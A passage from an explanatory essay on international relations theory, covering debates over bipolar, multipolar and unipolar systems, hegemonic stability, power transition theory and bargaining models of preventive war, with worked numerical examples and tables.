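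They argued that with more relationships, a state's opponent on one issue is more likely to be its partner on another, so each has something to lose by treating the other as an enemy in everything. With two opposed sides, nearly every dispute sets the same states against each other, and grievances accumulate.

Wayman added that a system with looser alignments has more states in the middle that can help settle disputes. In 1968, France offered Paris as a neutral meeting place for the United States and North Vietnam, and both accepted. But ties that cut across a dispute can also make it worse. A government that is losing on one issue may stir up another to split the coalition against it. Many Arab governments disliked Soviet communism, so the Soviet Union won favour with the more militant ones by arming them against Israel.

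Europe before 1914 is a hard case for Deutsch and Singer. Britain and Germany traded heavily and had worked together to contain the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, but went to war in 1914. Deutsch and Singer could answer that the powers had by then formed two blocs, and Wayman's index of alliance polarity supports that description. This answer is fair, but it narrows their claim to say that extra great powers soften quarrels only while they stay out of rigid blocs. Having more great powers does nothing to stop such blocs from forming.

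Deutsch and Singer also suggested that a government has to give a quarrel some minimum share of its attention before the quarrel can escalate. If each of n powers divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival gets a share of 1/(n − 1). With two powers, the single rival gets all of it, and with five, each rival gets a quarter. If the minimum were 20 per cent, for example, a state with five rivals would be exactly at it, and a state with six would be below it.

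They expected divided attention to slow arms races of the kind modelled by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist. In Richardson's model, a state adds arms in response to its rival's arms and holds back because of the cost of its own. Let *k* be how strongly a state responds to each rival and *a* be how strongly cost restrains it. Two identical states reach a steady level of arms if *a* is greater than *k*, and otherwise their arms keep growing.

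When the model is extended to n identical powers, the result depends on how each power divides its attention. If each responds to every rival as strongly as before, the race levels off only if a is greater than (n − 1)k, so five powers need four times as much restraint as two. If each instead divides the same total response among its rivals, the response to each falls to k/(n − 1), and the race levels off if a is greater than k, as it does with two powers. Each race between two rivals is slower, but a power faces more of them, and the two effects cancel. Five powers are calmer than two only if the response to each rival falls more than in proportion to attention, or if a threshold like the one Deutsch and Singer suggested applies.

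*Modeling a Multipolar Arms Race* (Dresselhaus, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, Davis, extended Richardson's model more generally. Every stable solution for two parties can be extended to a stable solution for more, and some solutions that are stable with several parties become unstable when only two remain. The second result can occur when one state arms less because another arms more, as a state might if an ally protects it. So adding powers to Richardson's model does not have to make an arms race worse, and can sometimes stabilize it.

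Deutsch and Singer expected even a system with many powers to destroy itself in the long run. By one count they cited, the number of Italian city-states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 in 1527. They thought a system of two tight blocs would probably break down sooner. In 1964 they hoped that a move towards several powers would allow time to find a better basis for order, if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

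### An illustration with two powers and five

A simple calculation shows why the two camps can start from the same number of pairs and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose, for illustration, that two great powers have a 1 per cent chance of going to war in any year, and that three more great powers then appear, making ten pairs. The total risk depends on how the risk for each pair changes. In the table, the risk with two powers is set to 1.

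| Assumption about each pair | Risk per pair with five powers | Total for all ten pairs | Total for any one power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk stays the same | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| It falls with one side's attention | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| It falls with both sides' attention multiplied together | 1/16 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

Under the first assumption, the total annual risk rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Under the second it rises to 2.5 per cent, and under the third it falls to about 0.6 per cent. Adding up the risks is inexact, because two wars could break out in the same year, but the error is small at these levels.

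The second assumption is reasonable if one determined attacker is enough to start a war. The victim's attention may then make little difference, except that a distracted victim could be easier to attack. The third is reasonable if wars grow out of mutual escalation, which requires both sides to be absorbed in the quarrel. Germany's attack on Poland in 1939 fits the second better, while the mobilisations of July 1914 look more like the third. Whether more great powers mean more war or less depends on how the risk for each pair changes as powers are added. Waltz did not show that it stays roughly constant, and Deutsch and Singer did not show that it falls fast enough to make up for the extra pairs.

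Under the second assumption, war somewhere in the system is two and a half times as likely (second-to-last column), but any one power is no more likely than before to be in a war (last column). A government concerned only with its own safety could be indifferent to the change, while someone worried about any great-power war would oppose it.

The calculation also assumes that states divide their attention equally, but a state usually watches its most dangerous rival most closely. Suppose that two of the five powers give each other 70 per cent of their attention and split the rest equally, while the other three treat all their rivals alike. The total risk under the third assumption then rises from 0.625 to about 0.83. If the two rivals give each other 90 per cent, it rises to about 1.05, slightly more than with two powers, so one intense rivalry can cancel the whole benefit of divided attention.

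The pairs are also not independent. In 1914 a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia brought in Russia, then Germany and France, and then Britain. A sum over pairs counts the wars that could start but doesn't measure how far they spread.

### Rare wars, large wars and Rosecrance's compromise

Rosecrance (1966), in *Bipolarity, multipolarity, and the future*, took a position between the two camps. He expected conflicts to be more frequent with several great powers but more dangerous with two, since each dispute between two powers risks becoming a test of their whole relationship. He thought the best arrangement would combine features of both, which he called bi-multipolarity. The two strongest states would restrain conflicts elsewhere, while the other powers would act as mediators and buffers between those two.

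The compromise works only if the two strongest states cooperate to restrain conflicts elsewhere, or at least avoid taking opposite sides in them. During the Cold War they often took opposite sides. The other powers also have to be strong enough to be worth listening to, without becoming prizes the two compete for.

Rosecrance and Wayman disagree about the size of wars in a bipolar system. Wayman expected wars to stay smaller when two states are far stronger than the rest, because neither has to follow an ally into a general war. Wayman was thinking mainly of wars that begin with the leading powers' allies, while Rosecrance was thinking of a war between the two powers themselves. Wayman acknowledged that a clash between the superpowers could still become a nuclear war. Both may be right, since most wars in a bipolar system could stay small while the worst possible one is larger than any before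 it.

### Where the two camps disagree

Some of the dispute comes from how systems are classified, as with the war between Athens and Sparta that began in the fifth century BC. Mearsheimer mentions the two cities as an apparently bipolar system that was warlike, which counts against the view that two great powers are safer than many. Wayman classes the same system as multipolar in power because each city relied on a coalition for its security. Athens could not let the navy of Corcyra, a friendly city, fall to Corinth, and Sparta could not risk losing Corinth as an ally. On Wayman's classification, the war supports Waltz's argument about self-reliance. But classifying systems by how far the leading states depend on allies builds part of Waltz's explanation into the definition, so it is unsurprising if wars that allies helped to start turn out to be multipolar.

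The disagreement about uncertainty is substantive. In 2000, Waltz still argued that uncertainty about states' relative strength multiplies as their number grows, and that the strength and unity of coalitions are hard to estimate. Deutsch and Singer could accept both claims and still expect fewer wars, because a government that cannot tell who will oppose it has a reason to be careful.

Britain's experience in the 1930s partly supports both sides. In December 1937 the British chiefs of staff warned that the country could not protect itself and its empire against Germany, Italy and Japan at the same time. Having three possible enemies made Britain slower to confront any one of them, much as Deutsch and Singer would expect. That delay also gave Germany time to rearm and take territory, which is the danger Waltz had in mind.

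Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that both camps assume leaders respond to uncertainty in the same way. Some leaders become cautious when they cannot predict the result of a war, and others gamble. If both kinds are common, the extra uncertainty in a system with many powers will prevent some wars and cause others, so the number of great powers may have no consistent effect on war. In 1938, when neither Chamberlain nor Hitler could be sure which states would fight over Czechoslovakia, Chamberlain sought a settlement and Hitler was prepared to risk war.

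## Whether one dominant power keeps the peace

The debate over whether two great powers or several make war less likely left out a world with only one. Waltz thought two was the smallest possible number, and he did not say until a 2011 interview that he would add something about unipolarity if he were writing *Theory of International Politics* again. Jervis (2009) observed in *Unipolarity* that scholars had no powerful theory of how a unipolar system works and little evidence about it.

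Two arguments connect a single dominant state with peace. Hegemonic stability theory credits the order that the dominant state maintains. The other argument is that the dominant state's lead is so large that no other state competes with it for first place.

### Preponderance, hegemony and empire

The two arguments concern different kinds of dominance. A preponderant state, or unipole, is far stronger than any other. A hegemon also sets rules for other states and enforces them. An empire governs other peoples, either directly or through rulers it controls.

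In March 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq from Turkey as well as from Kuwait, but the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops in. The invasion went ahead without a ground attack from Turkey. The United States was preponderant, but it could not make a much weaker ally obey. The Soviet Union was a hegemon in eastern Europe. It sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to make their governments obey, although both remained separate states with seats at the United Nations. Britain ruled India as part of its empire.

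In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro says unipolarity would end if a dominant state could control how all other states behave abroad. That state would be a hegemon, and anarchy would be over. No state has ever had this control worldwide. Many scholars use "hegemon" more loosely, for a leader whose rules most states follow most of the time, and hegemonic stability theory relies on this looser sense. A unipole is also far less powerful than a singleton, since other states can defy it.

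By Monteiro's definition, the only unipolar system of independent states in history began when the Cold War ended. Napoleon's Europe was not unipolar because France could not match Britain at sea. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the system was not yet unipolar because the Soviet army was stronger on land in Europe and Asia.

### Who pays for order

Hegemonic stability theory grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because no state stabilised the world economy. A stabiliser has to keep its market open to goods that others cannot sell elsewhere, keep lending abroad during a downturn, and lend to banks in a panic. Britain had done much of this before 1914 but could no longer afford it. The United States could afford it, but raised its tariffs in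 1930.

Kindleberger treated stability as a public good. States enjoy it whether or not they pay for it, and one state's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest, so each has a reason to let others pay. Suppose an open trading order costs 30 units a year to maintain and brings benefits worth 100, which states receive in proportion to the size of their economies. A state with 40 per cent of the world economy receives 40 and will pay the whole 30 if it has to. If there are five equal states, each receives 20 and none will pay 30 alone, so the order may collapse even though it is worth more than three times its cost.

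*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal 1985) separates a benevolent version of this argument from a coercive one. In the benevolent version, the leader pays and the others get a free ride. In the coercive version, the leader makes the others contribute, so it may gain more from the order than they do. Both versions assume that several states cannot act together to supply the good, an assumption Snidal thought was often wrong. In the example, any two of the five equal states could split the cost, paying 15 each to receive 20 each. A leader's decline could even improve matters if it made more states share the cost and gave them more say.

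The two states still have to trust each other to pay, since each would rather be one of the three that pay nothing. Bailin, in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argued that a few great powers can stabilise the world economy together, but only if they have an institution that makes promises harder to break. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, held that a leader can help create such institutions and that they may outlast its dominance, because keeping an institution going is easier than building one.

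Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reviewed Snidal's objection and two others. One is that a hegemon may not want free trade, because a very large importer can sometimes gain from a tariff by buying less and so lowering the world price of what it still buys. The other is that free trade may not be a public good, since a country can open its market to some states and close it to others. Cohen (2008) writes in *International Political Economy* that the theory remained a major topic for American scholars in that field for two decades and then faded.

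Kindleberger was explaining a depression, so applying his argument to war takes a further step. The depression helped bring Hitler to power, so economic order can matter a great deal for peace. But military protection fits the public-goods argument less well than financial stability does, because the United States can defend Japan and decline to defend Ukraine. It can therefore charge for protection or withdraw it, and states outside its alliances may feel less safe because of them.

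### Gilpin's cycle of order and war

The political scientist Robert Gilpin applied the idea of hegemonic order to war in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), describing war as part of a cycle.

1. The winner of a great war sets rules about territory, trade and status that suit its interests. Other states follow them because they benefit, or because they respect or fear the winner's power.
2. Over time, the leader's costs of defending this order grow faster than its income, while its technology and methods spread to other states.
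3. Some of those states become stronger than their place in the order reflects, and begin to expect more gain than loss from changing it.
4. The leader can raise more revenue, give up commitments or attack a challenger early. If it cannot bring its power and commitments back into line, the usual result is a hegemonic war, a general war over who will lead.

Conclusion: hegemony brings a period of order, which usually ends in a very large war.

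Gilpin's examples include the war between Athens and Sparta, the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Power transition theory, which is closely related to Gilpin's, focuses on the moment when a challenger catches up with the dominant power.

Nineteenth-century Britain does not fit step (1) well. It led the world in trade, finance and naval power, but its army was too small to impose rules on the continent. It could not stop Prussia from defeating Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 to 1871. Hegemonic stability theorists credit Britain with the peace among the great powers from 1815 to 1853, while Mearsheimer credits the rough equality of those powers, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

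The United States later overtook Britain without fighting it, which is a problem for the claim that such changes usually end in war. Gilpin's theory allows for this because a declining leader can retreat, as Britain did before 1914 when it gave up commitments in the Americas and made agreements with Japan, France and Russia. But if a leader can retreat successfully, whether war follows depends largely on its government's choice, which the distribution of power does not determine.

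### A lead too large to challenge

Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead discouraged war even without an elaborate system of rules.

1. The United States is far ahead of every other state in all the important kinds of power.
2. No other state can expect to win a war or a long rivalry against it, so none competes for first place.
3. Arming or allying against it would cost the other major powers more than they would gain, so they accept its lead.
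4. The United States has the means and the motive to calm disputes among those powers, which know that the side it backs will probably win.

Conclusion: war among the strongest states is unlikely as long as the lead lasts and the United States stays involved.

Wohlforth developed (1) and (3) in a later chapter, *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002). Around 2000 the United States spent only 3 to 4 per cent of its output on its armed forces, but it accounted for 55 per cent of military spending by the seven strongest states and 80 per cent of their spending on military research and development. Earlier leading states had been either naval and commercial powers or land powers, never both.

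For (3), Wohlforth cited Europe in May 1811. Napoleon had beaten five coalitions and controlled most of the continent. Russia, the only other empire that could have joined Britain against France, was cooperating with France. A coalition succeeded only after Napoleon invaded Russia and his losses there and in Spain showed that France was weaker than others had thought.

Wohlforth gave three reasons why balancing against a leading state is difficult. Each state is tempted to leave the work to others. States also care more about their neighbours than about the world as a whole; Russia, for example, had ambitions in the Ottoman Empire that Britain opposed. And states that join an alliance give up some of their independence. Past a certain threshold, the leader is so strong that balancing is not worth trying.

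Geography lowers that threshold for the United States. It lies across an ocean from the other major powers, which are close to one another. If Japan built forces large enough to worry the United States, those forces would worry China first. Most of the major powers in fact cut their military spending after 1991.

Some critics think Wohlforth looked for the wrong kind of resistance. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne argued that states which do not fear an American attack may still build up their forces so that they can act without American permission, which he called leash-slipping. The European Union's defence plans after the Kosovo war of 1999 are an example. Others use the term soft balancing for diplomatic resistance, such as the French, German and Russian opposition to the invasion of Iraq. But none of this resistance came close to matching American power, and (3) requires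 only that it did not.

The condition that the United States stays involved is weaker. Kupchan, writing in the same 2002 volume, expected American engagement to shrink as the Cold War generation retired. A month into the Kosovo war, before any American had died, the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on a motion to endorse the bombing. Kupchan thought the attacks of September 2001 had only briefly reversed this decline in engagement. The United States then fought in Afghanistan for twenty years, so the retreat was at least slower than he expected. Still, a lead in power that makes foreign threats seem remote also gives voters less reason to pay for keeping the peace abroad.

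### Wars against weaker states

Monteiro accepts that nobody will fight the United States for first place, but argues that unipolarity creates other wars. He divides the remaining states into major powers, which can deter any attacker, usually with nuclear weapons, and minor powers, which cannot. During the Cold War, a minor power threatened by one superpower could seek protection from the other, but under unipolarity there is no other superpower to ask. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that the country no longer had a patron.

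A minor power under pressure from the leading state can give in, and most do. One that refuses has to protect itself, and nuclear weapons would protect it best. The leading state has strong reasons to prevent this, because a nuclear-armed government is very hard to coerce or overthrow. The minor power may risk war rather than accept the certain loss of its nuclear programme, and the leading state may choose to attack before the weapons are ready.

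How often this happens, and who fights, depends on the leading state's strategy. Under defensive dominance, it tries to preserve existing borders, alliances and the distribution of power. Minor powers may still arm because they cannot be sure this restraint will last. They may also misjudge which small changes the leading state will tolerate, as Saddam Hussein did in 1990 when he thought the United States would accept his conquest of Kuwait.

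Under offensive dominance, the leading state tries to change borders, alliances or the distribution of power in its own favour. Monteiro's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told American diplomats that North Korea had nuclear weapons.

Under disengagement, the leading state stays out of other regions. It fights less, but the states there lose its protection and may fight one another. Monteiro argues that disengagement keeps the leader out of war only if it is complete and worldwide, since any remaining forces or alliances would alarm minor powers. The United States has never tried this, so there is no record to test his claim against.

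The evidence on nuclear weapons is mixed. North Korea's programme dates from the 1960s and Iran's from the 1950s, long before unipolarity, and North Korea is the only American adversary to acquire its first nuclear weapons since 1991. But Monteiro expected the United States to use force against Iran's programme if necessary, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

In a later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro concluded that American preponderance could last a long time but would probably bring frequent conflict. To preserve its preponderance, the United States would have to stay militarily engaged while accommodating the economic growth of its main competitors.

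### Counting the wars after 1990

Monteiro counts four American wars between 1990 and 2011: over Kuwait, over Kosovo, in Afghanistan and in Iraq. The United States was at war in 13 of those 22 years. The period made up less than a tenth of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's years at war. The first two rows of the table give Monteiro's comparison with earlier periods, and the third divides the same wars by calendar time.

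| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars per great power per year | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.182 |
| Wars involving a great power, per decade | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

A great-power year is one calendar year for one great power, so a system with six great powers has six great-power years in each calendar year. Per great-power year, unipolarity looks by far the most warlike. Per calendar year, however, wars involving a great power were more common under multipolarity. The first measure is better for estimating how often the leading state will fight, and the second for estimating how often such wars will break out anywhere.

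The 59 per cent also depends heavily on the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Without them, the United States was at war in only 2 of the 22 years, or 9 per cent. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called Monteiro's measure a convoluted way of naming those two wars. He added that both soon turned from wars between states into campaigns against insurgents, and that these campaigns accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990.

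Counting only the years in which American forces fought another country's government gives 4 out of 22, or 18 per cent, the same as for the multipolar period. Monteiro's total of 14 Cold War years at war is too low to include the Soviet Union's decade of fighting insurgents in Afghanistan. Adding ten years for it would raise the bipolar share from 16 to about 27 per cent. The American record after 1990 is still striking, but the contrast with earlier periods is smaller than it appears in the table.

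Wohlforth described unipolarity as "The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." He pointed to the number of wars, how many people they killed and the chance that any given state was at war. He conceded that his 1999 argument had covered only the major powers, and that even there it depended on the United States choosing to provide security. He also doubted that lacking a patron makes minor powers less safe overall, since many scholars think superpower support made regional wars deadlier during the Cold War.

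Wohlforth reached his verdict in 2012, before Russia began the largest war in Europe since 1945 and before a civil war in Ethiopia killed, by some estimates, hundreds of thousands of people. These wars count against unipolarity only if the world was still unipolar when they began.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the wars are sorted by who fights whom.

| Who fights | Wohlforth's expectation | Monteiro's expectation | Cases since 1990 |
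|---|---|---|---|
| The leader and a major power | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | None |
| Two major powers | Unlikely while the leader is engaged | Likelier if it disengages or is distracted | India and Pakistan, 1999 |
| The leader and a minor power | Unlikely, since minor powers give in | Likely under either form of dominance | Iraq, 1991 and 2003; Serbia, 1999 |
| A major and a minor power | Argument applies with less force | Possible under any strategy | Russia and Ukraine, 2022 |

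The two clearly disagree only about wars between the leader and minor powers, and there the record supports Monteiro. As he would predict, India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, while the United States was busy in Kosovo. But Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier.

The table has no row for great-power war because a unipolar system has only one great power. The absence of great-power war since 1991 therefore follows from the definition of unipolarity and is not evidence for Wohlforth's theory. Better evidence is that the United States has not fought Russia or China, though nuclear weapons could explain that too.

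### Evidence from older systems

There has been only one modern unipolar period, so some scholars have looked further back. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collects eight studies of ancient and non-European systems, including Assyria, Greece, Rome, India, China and the Americas before European conquest. It tests Waltz's claim that states everywhere tend to combine against a state that threatens to dominate them, and concludes that much of the conventional wisdom "does not survive contact with non-European evidence".

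Balancing against Assyria worked for a time and then failed. In 853 BC a coalition of kings from Syria and its neighbours, including Israel, fought the Assyrian army at Qarqar and checked its advance. About 120 years later, Israel and Damascus attacked Judah, and Judah's king asked Assyria for help. Assyria destroyed Damascus and soon afterwards Israel. In China, the state of Qin played its rivals off against one another and had conquered them all by 221 BC.

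These cases support Wohlforth's claim that local quarrels can prevent a coalition against the strongest state. They offer much less support for the claim that dominance is peaceful, which Kaufman and colleagues expressly set aside. Assyria and Qin gained their dominance through long and bloody wars, and Qin ended the system of independent states. Both also bordered the states they conquered and faced no nuclear weapons, so a leading state today would find conquest far harder. A set of cases that includes several famous empires could exaggerate how often balancing fails, so the editors also compared their results with a database covering most of the known history of international systems.

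East Asia under Chinese leadership is the most promising example of peaceful hegemony. The political scientist David Kang, who wrote the volume's chapter on the region from 1300 to 1900, argued that its smaller states accepted China's higher rank and in return kept their independence. Korean kings sent tribute and asked the Chinese emperor to confirm their titles, but they ran their own country. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), Kang counted only two large wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: China's occupation of Vietnam in the early fifteenth century and Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s.

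The count depends on leaving out the peoples to China's north and west. The Ming dynasty fought the Mongols repeatedly. The Manchus invaded Korea in 1627 and 1636 and then conquered China. In the 1750s their Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghar state in central Asia. Kang treats these peoples separately because they did not share the Confucian culture of Korea and Vietnam. If that is why they fought more, shared culture explains much of the peace and China's size explains less. Yuan-kang Wang argued in *Harmony and War* (2011) that Chinese rulers, Confucian or not, tended to attack when strong and defend when weak.

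### American decline and the risk of war

The recent debate is about whether the American lead still exists and what will happen as it shrinks. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) accepted that the United States had become less dominant over the previous twenty years. They argued that the world was still unipolar, partly because other states were not balancing against the United States as states did in earlier systems. But if the lack of balancing is used to show that the world is unipolar, it cannot also be independent evidence for Wohlforth's theory that unipolarity prevents balancing.

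Joshua Shifrinson replied on the Cato Institute's website that unipolarity was already over. One contribution to *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in the magazine Foreign Affairs, added that China can rival the United States without the best technology if it has enough that is good enough, and that the American technological lead might not decide a war between them. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, expects the new system to have two poles, the United States and China. If that is right, Waltz's arguments about two great powers apply again, rather than Wohlforth's about one.

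He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, think relative American decline appears inevitable and that President Trump's foreign and trade policies may speed it up. They build on Gilpin but doubt that the change will end in a hegemonic war, because nuclear weapons make a direct attack on a major power extremely dangerous and other military technologies now favour defenders. They do not rule out limited wars, or even a large one over Taiwan, but think these are unlikely to become a major war between the United States and China.

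Their most recent example of a peaceful change is the end of the Cold War. It is an imperfect precedent because Gilpin's theory concerns a leader that is losing its place, while the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower and its collapse left the leading state further ahead. America's overtaking of Britain is a closer match, but Britain had other rivals nearer home and the two countries had much in common, so it offers some hope for relations between the United States and China but is not a reliable guide to them.

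He and his colleagues also consider whether AI could restore one state's dominance. A monopoly on some foolproof offensive capability could prove their forecast wrong, but they think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread quickly. Segal, by contrast, suspects that most countries may never catch up in AI.

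## How shifts in power lead to war

The same great powers faced one another in Europe in 1910 and in 1914, but they went to war only in 1914. Neither the number of great powers nor the anarchy among them changed in those years, so neither can explain the difference. Their relative strength, however, was changing quickly. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905 and planned to have a much larger army by 1917. Some scholars therefore think that how quickly states gain and lose strength matters more than how many strong states there are.

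### Challengers that catch up

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958), and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980).

1. One dominant state leads the international order and benefits most from its rules.
2. A state's power depends mainly on its population, its productivity and its government's ability to draw on both. Industrialisation changes these far more than alliances do.
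3. States industrialise at different times, so a large latecomer can catch up with the dominant state within a few decades.
4. A latecomer that gains little from the existing order will want to change it. Once it is about as strong as the dominant state, it has a real chance of doing so by force.

Conclusion: a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state or overtakes it.

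Organski argues that a clear lead in power is safer than equality, because the weaker side cannot win and the stronger side does not need to fight. This contradicts the balance-of-power view that equality keeps states cautious.

Organski and Kugler compared pairs of leading powers over periods of about twenty years, using national output to measure power. Of the twenty cases among the strongest contenders, five ended in war, all of them among the ten in which one state overtook the other. Overtaking therefore looked almost necessary for a major war but far from sufficient. However, twenty cases is a small sample, and one world war can count as several cases.

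*Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo* (Kim 1992) extended the test back to 1648–1815. Industrialisation could not explain changes in power that early, so Kim dropped (2) and added the strength of each state's likely allies to its own. War was most likely when the challenger and its allies had caught up with the dominant power. As the weaker side went from 15 per cent of the stronger side's strength to equality, the estimated probability of war rose by about 34 percentage points.

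Kim's result supports the claim about equality more than any claim about speed, since two states can stay equal for decades. Kim also left out Austria and Prussia, partly for lack of naval data, although both were at the centre of Europe's eighteenth-century wars. The cases overlap too. Ten pairs come from the years 1800 to 1815 alone, and Kim warned that some of these states did not act independently of one another.

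The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow also compiled data on wars since 1648 but found no support for power transition theory. In his data, rising and dominant powers fought for standing far more often than for security or material gain. This conflicts less with Kim's finding than it seems to, because Kim compared the opponents' strength and Lebow classified their motives. A rising state may fight for standing because others still treat it as second-rate.

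### States that expect to decline

Power transition theory does not easily explain why a challenger that is growing faster than its rival would start a war, since it would do better to wait. Copeland (2000), in *The Origins of Major War*, argues that the state that starts a major war is usually one that is strong now but expects to decline. Such a state has most to fear if it leads in arms but trails in economic strength, population and territory, because it then has little hope of keeping its lead. Before 1914, for example, Germany had a stronger army than Russia but less than half its population.

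Copeland thinks the number of great powers affects which declining states will risk war. In a multipolar system, a declining state has to be much stronger than each of the others before it will attack. If it is only their equal, even defeating one rival would exhaust it while the rest stayed out of the war, and several might combine against it. In a bipolar system, a declining state has only one rival to defeat, so it may attack even if it is equal to that rival or somewhat weaker.

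This goes against Waltz's view that two great powers are safer than several. Copeland's bipolar cases include Sparta's war with Athens, although Wayman classifies that system as multipolar in power. Copeland also studies the early Cold War and the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, in which leaders risked a major war without fighting one. Including crises lengthens a short list of cases, but researchers then have to judge how close each crisis came to war.

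### Why the two sides do not settle

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now, but its rival would usually rather make concessions than be attacked. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a theory of war has to explain why the two sides do not reach a deal.

Suppose two states dispute $100. War would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning everything, so war is worth $30 to each. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A would win, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the stakes. If neither state likes gambling for its own sake, neither prefers war to a peaceful split that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The more war costs, the wider this range becomes.

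The argument also assumes that the states can divide what they want, which they can often do by paying compensation or trading one issue for another. A throne is harder to share, but Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a bargain better than war exists even then. For example, the claimants could draw lots, each with the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the destruction, but the loser might fight anyway.

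Fearon concluded that rational governments miss such bargains for two main reasons. One is that they have private information and an incentive to hide or distort it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win.

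Misjudging an opponent's strength may be less important than misjudging its willingness to fight. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a rival's firmness during a crisis convinced leaders that it was militarily stronger than they had thought. Better information can also make war more likely. Powell pointed out that during 1939 Britain became surer of Hitler's aims and less willing to satisfy them. A few days before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

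The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. This can lead to a preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Even if the declining state doesn't expect an attack, it may fear the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival is stronger. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states would prefer a guarantee of future restraint, but both know it would be worthless.

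Commitment problems can also arise when attackers have a large advantage or when the disputed territory is a source of military power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell showed that these problems work the same way as preventive war, because a state that gives up a strategic island or passes up the chance to strike first makes its rival stronger in the next round of bargaining.

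### A worked example of preventive war

Suppose A and B dispute a province that yields 1 unit of revenue each period. Both value a unit next period at 0.9 of a unit now, so the whole stream of revenue is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units. War costs each side 1 unit, and the winner takes all the revenue from then on. A's probability of winning is 0.7 if they fight now, but 0.4 if they fight in any later period.

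Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to A. To keep the peace, B can give A at most the whole unit this period. From the next period B could get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 10 − 5 = 5 for A. The best peaceful offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to A, which is less than 6, so A fights. B would promise A more, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

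If A's chance of winning falls only to 0.6, B could get just 3 by fighting later. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (6 + 1) = 7.3 to A, so A no longer needs to fight.

These figures are upper limits, because they give A everything that B saves by avoiding a later war. In Fearon's model the rising state, B, makes every demand, so it would later leave A only what A could get by fighting. If A's chance of winning falls to 0.6, A could get 5 by fighting later, so peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 to A, and A would still fight now. The table shows what fighting and peace are worth to A under both assumptions, and adds two variations.

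| What changes | Fighting now | Peace at best for A | Peace at best if B sets later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance falls to 0.4 next period | 6 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| A's chance falls to 0.6 next period | 6 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| A's chance falls to 0.4 in three equal steps | 6 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| A's chance falls to 0.4 next period, and war costs each side 2 | 5 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

A declines by the same total amount in the first and third rows, but a slower decline gives B time to compensate A while A is still strong. In the last row, war would destroy more, so the two sides have more to share if they avoid it. Either change can prevent the war, but only if A gets enough of what the two sides save by keeping the peace.

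In general, Powell shows, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the first case the surplus is 2. The amount B could secure by fighting rises from 2 now to 5 next period, which is worth 4.5 today, so the shift is 2.5. When A's chance falls only to 0.6, the shift is 0.7. Powell found that the same condition explains why war breaks out in the shifting-power model in his 1999 book, *In the Shadow of Power*.

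Economic growth rarely changes the odds of victory this fast. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts usually come from military programmes, especially nuclear ones, and fears of preventive attacks on AI projects rest on similar reasoning. A change of alliance can also transform the odds within weeks. Realignment can change the balance much more when there are several great powers, so their number may matter after all. With more great powers, there is also more private information about who would join a war, a point close to Waltz's argument about miscalculation.

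### When power and benefits do not match

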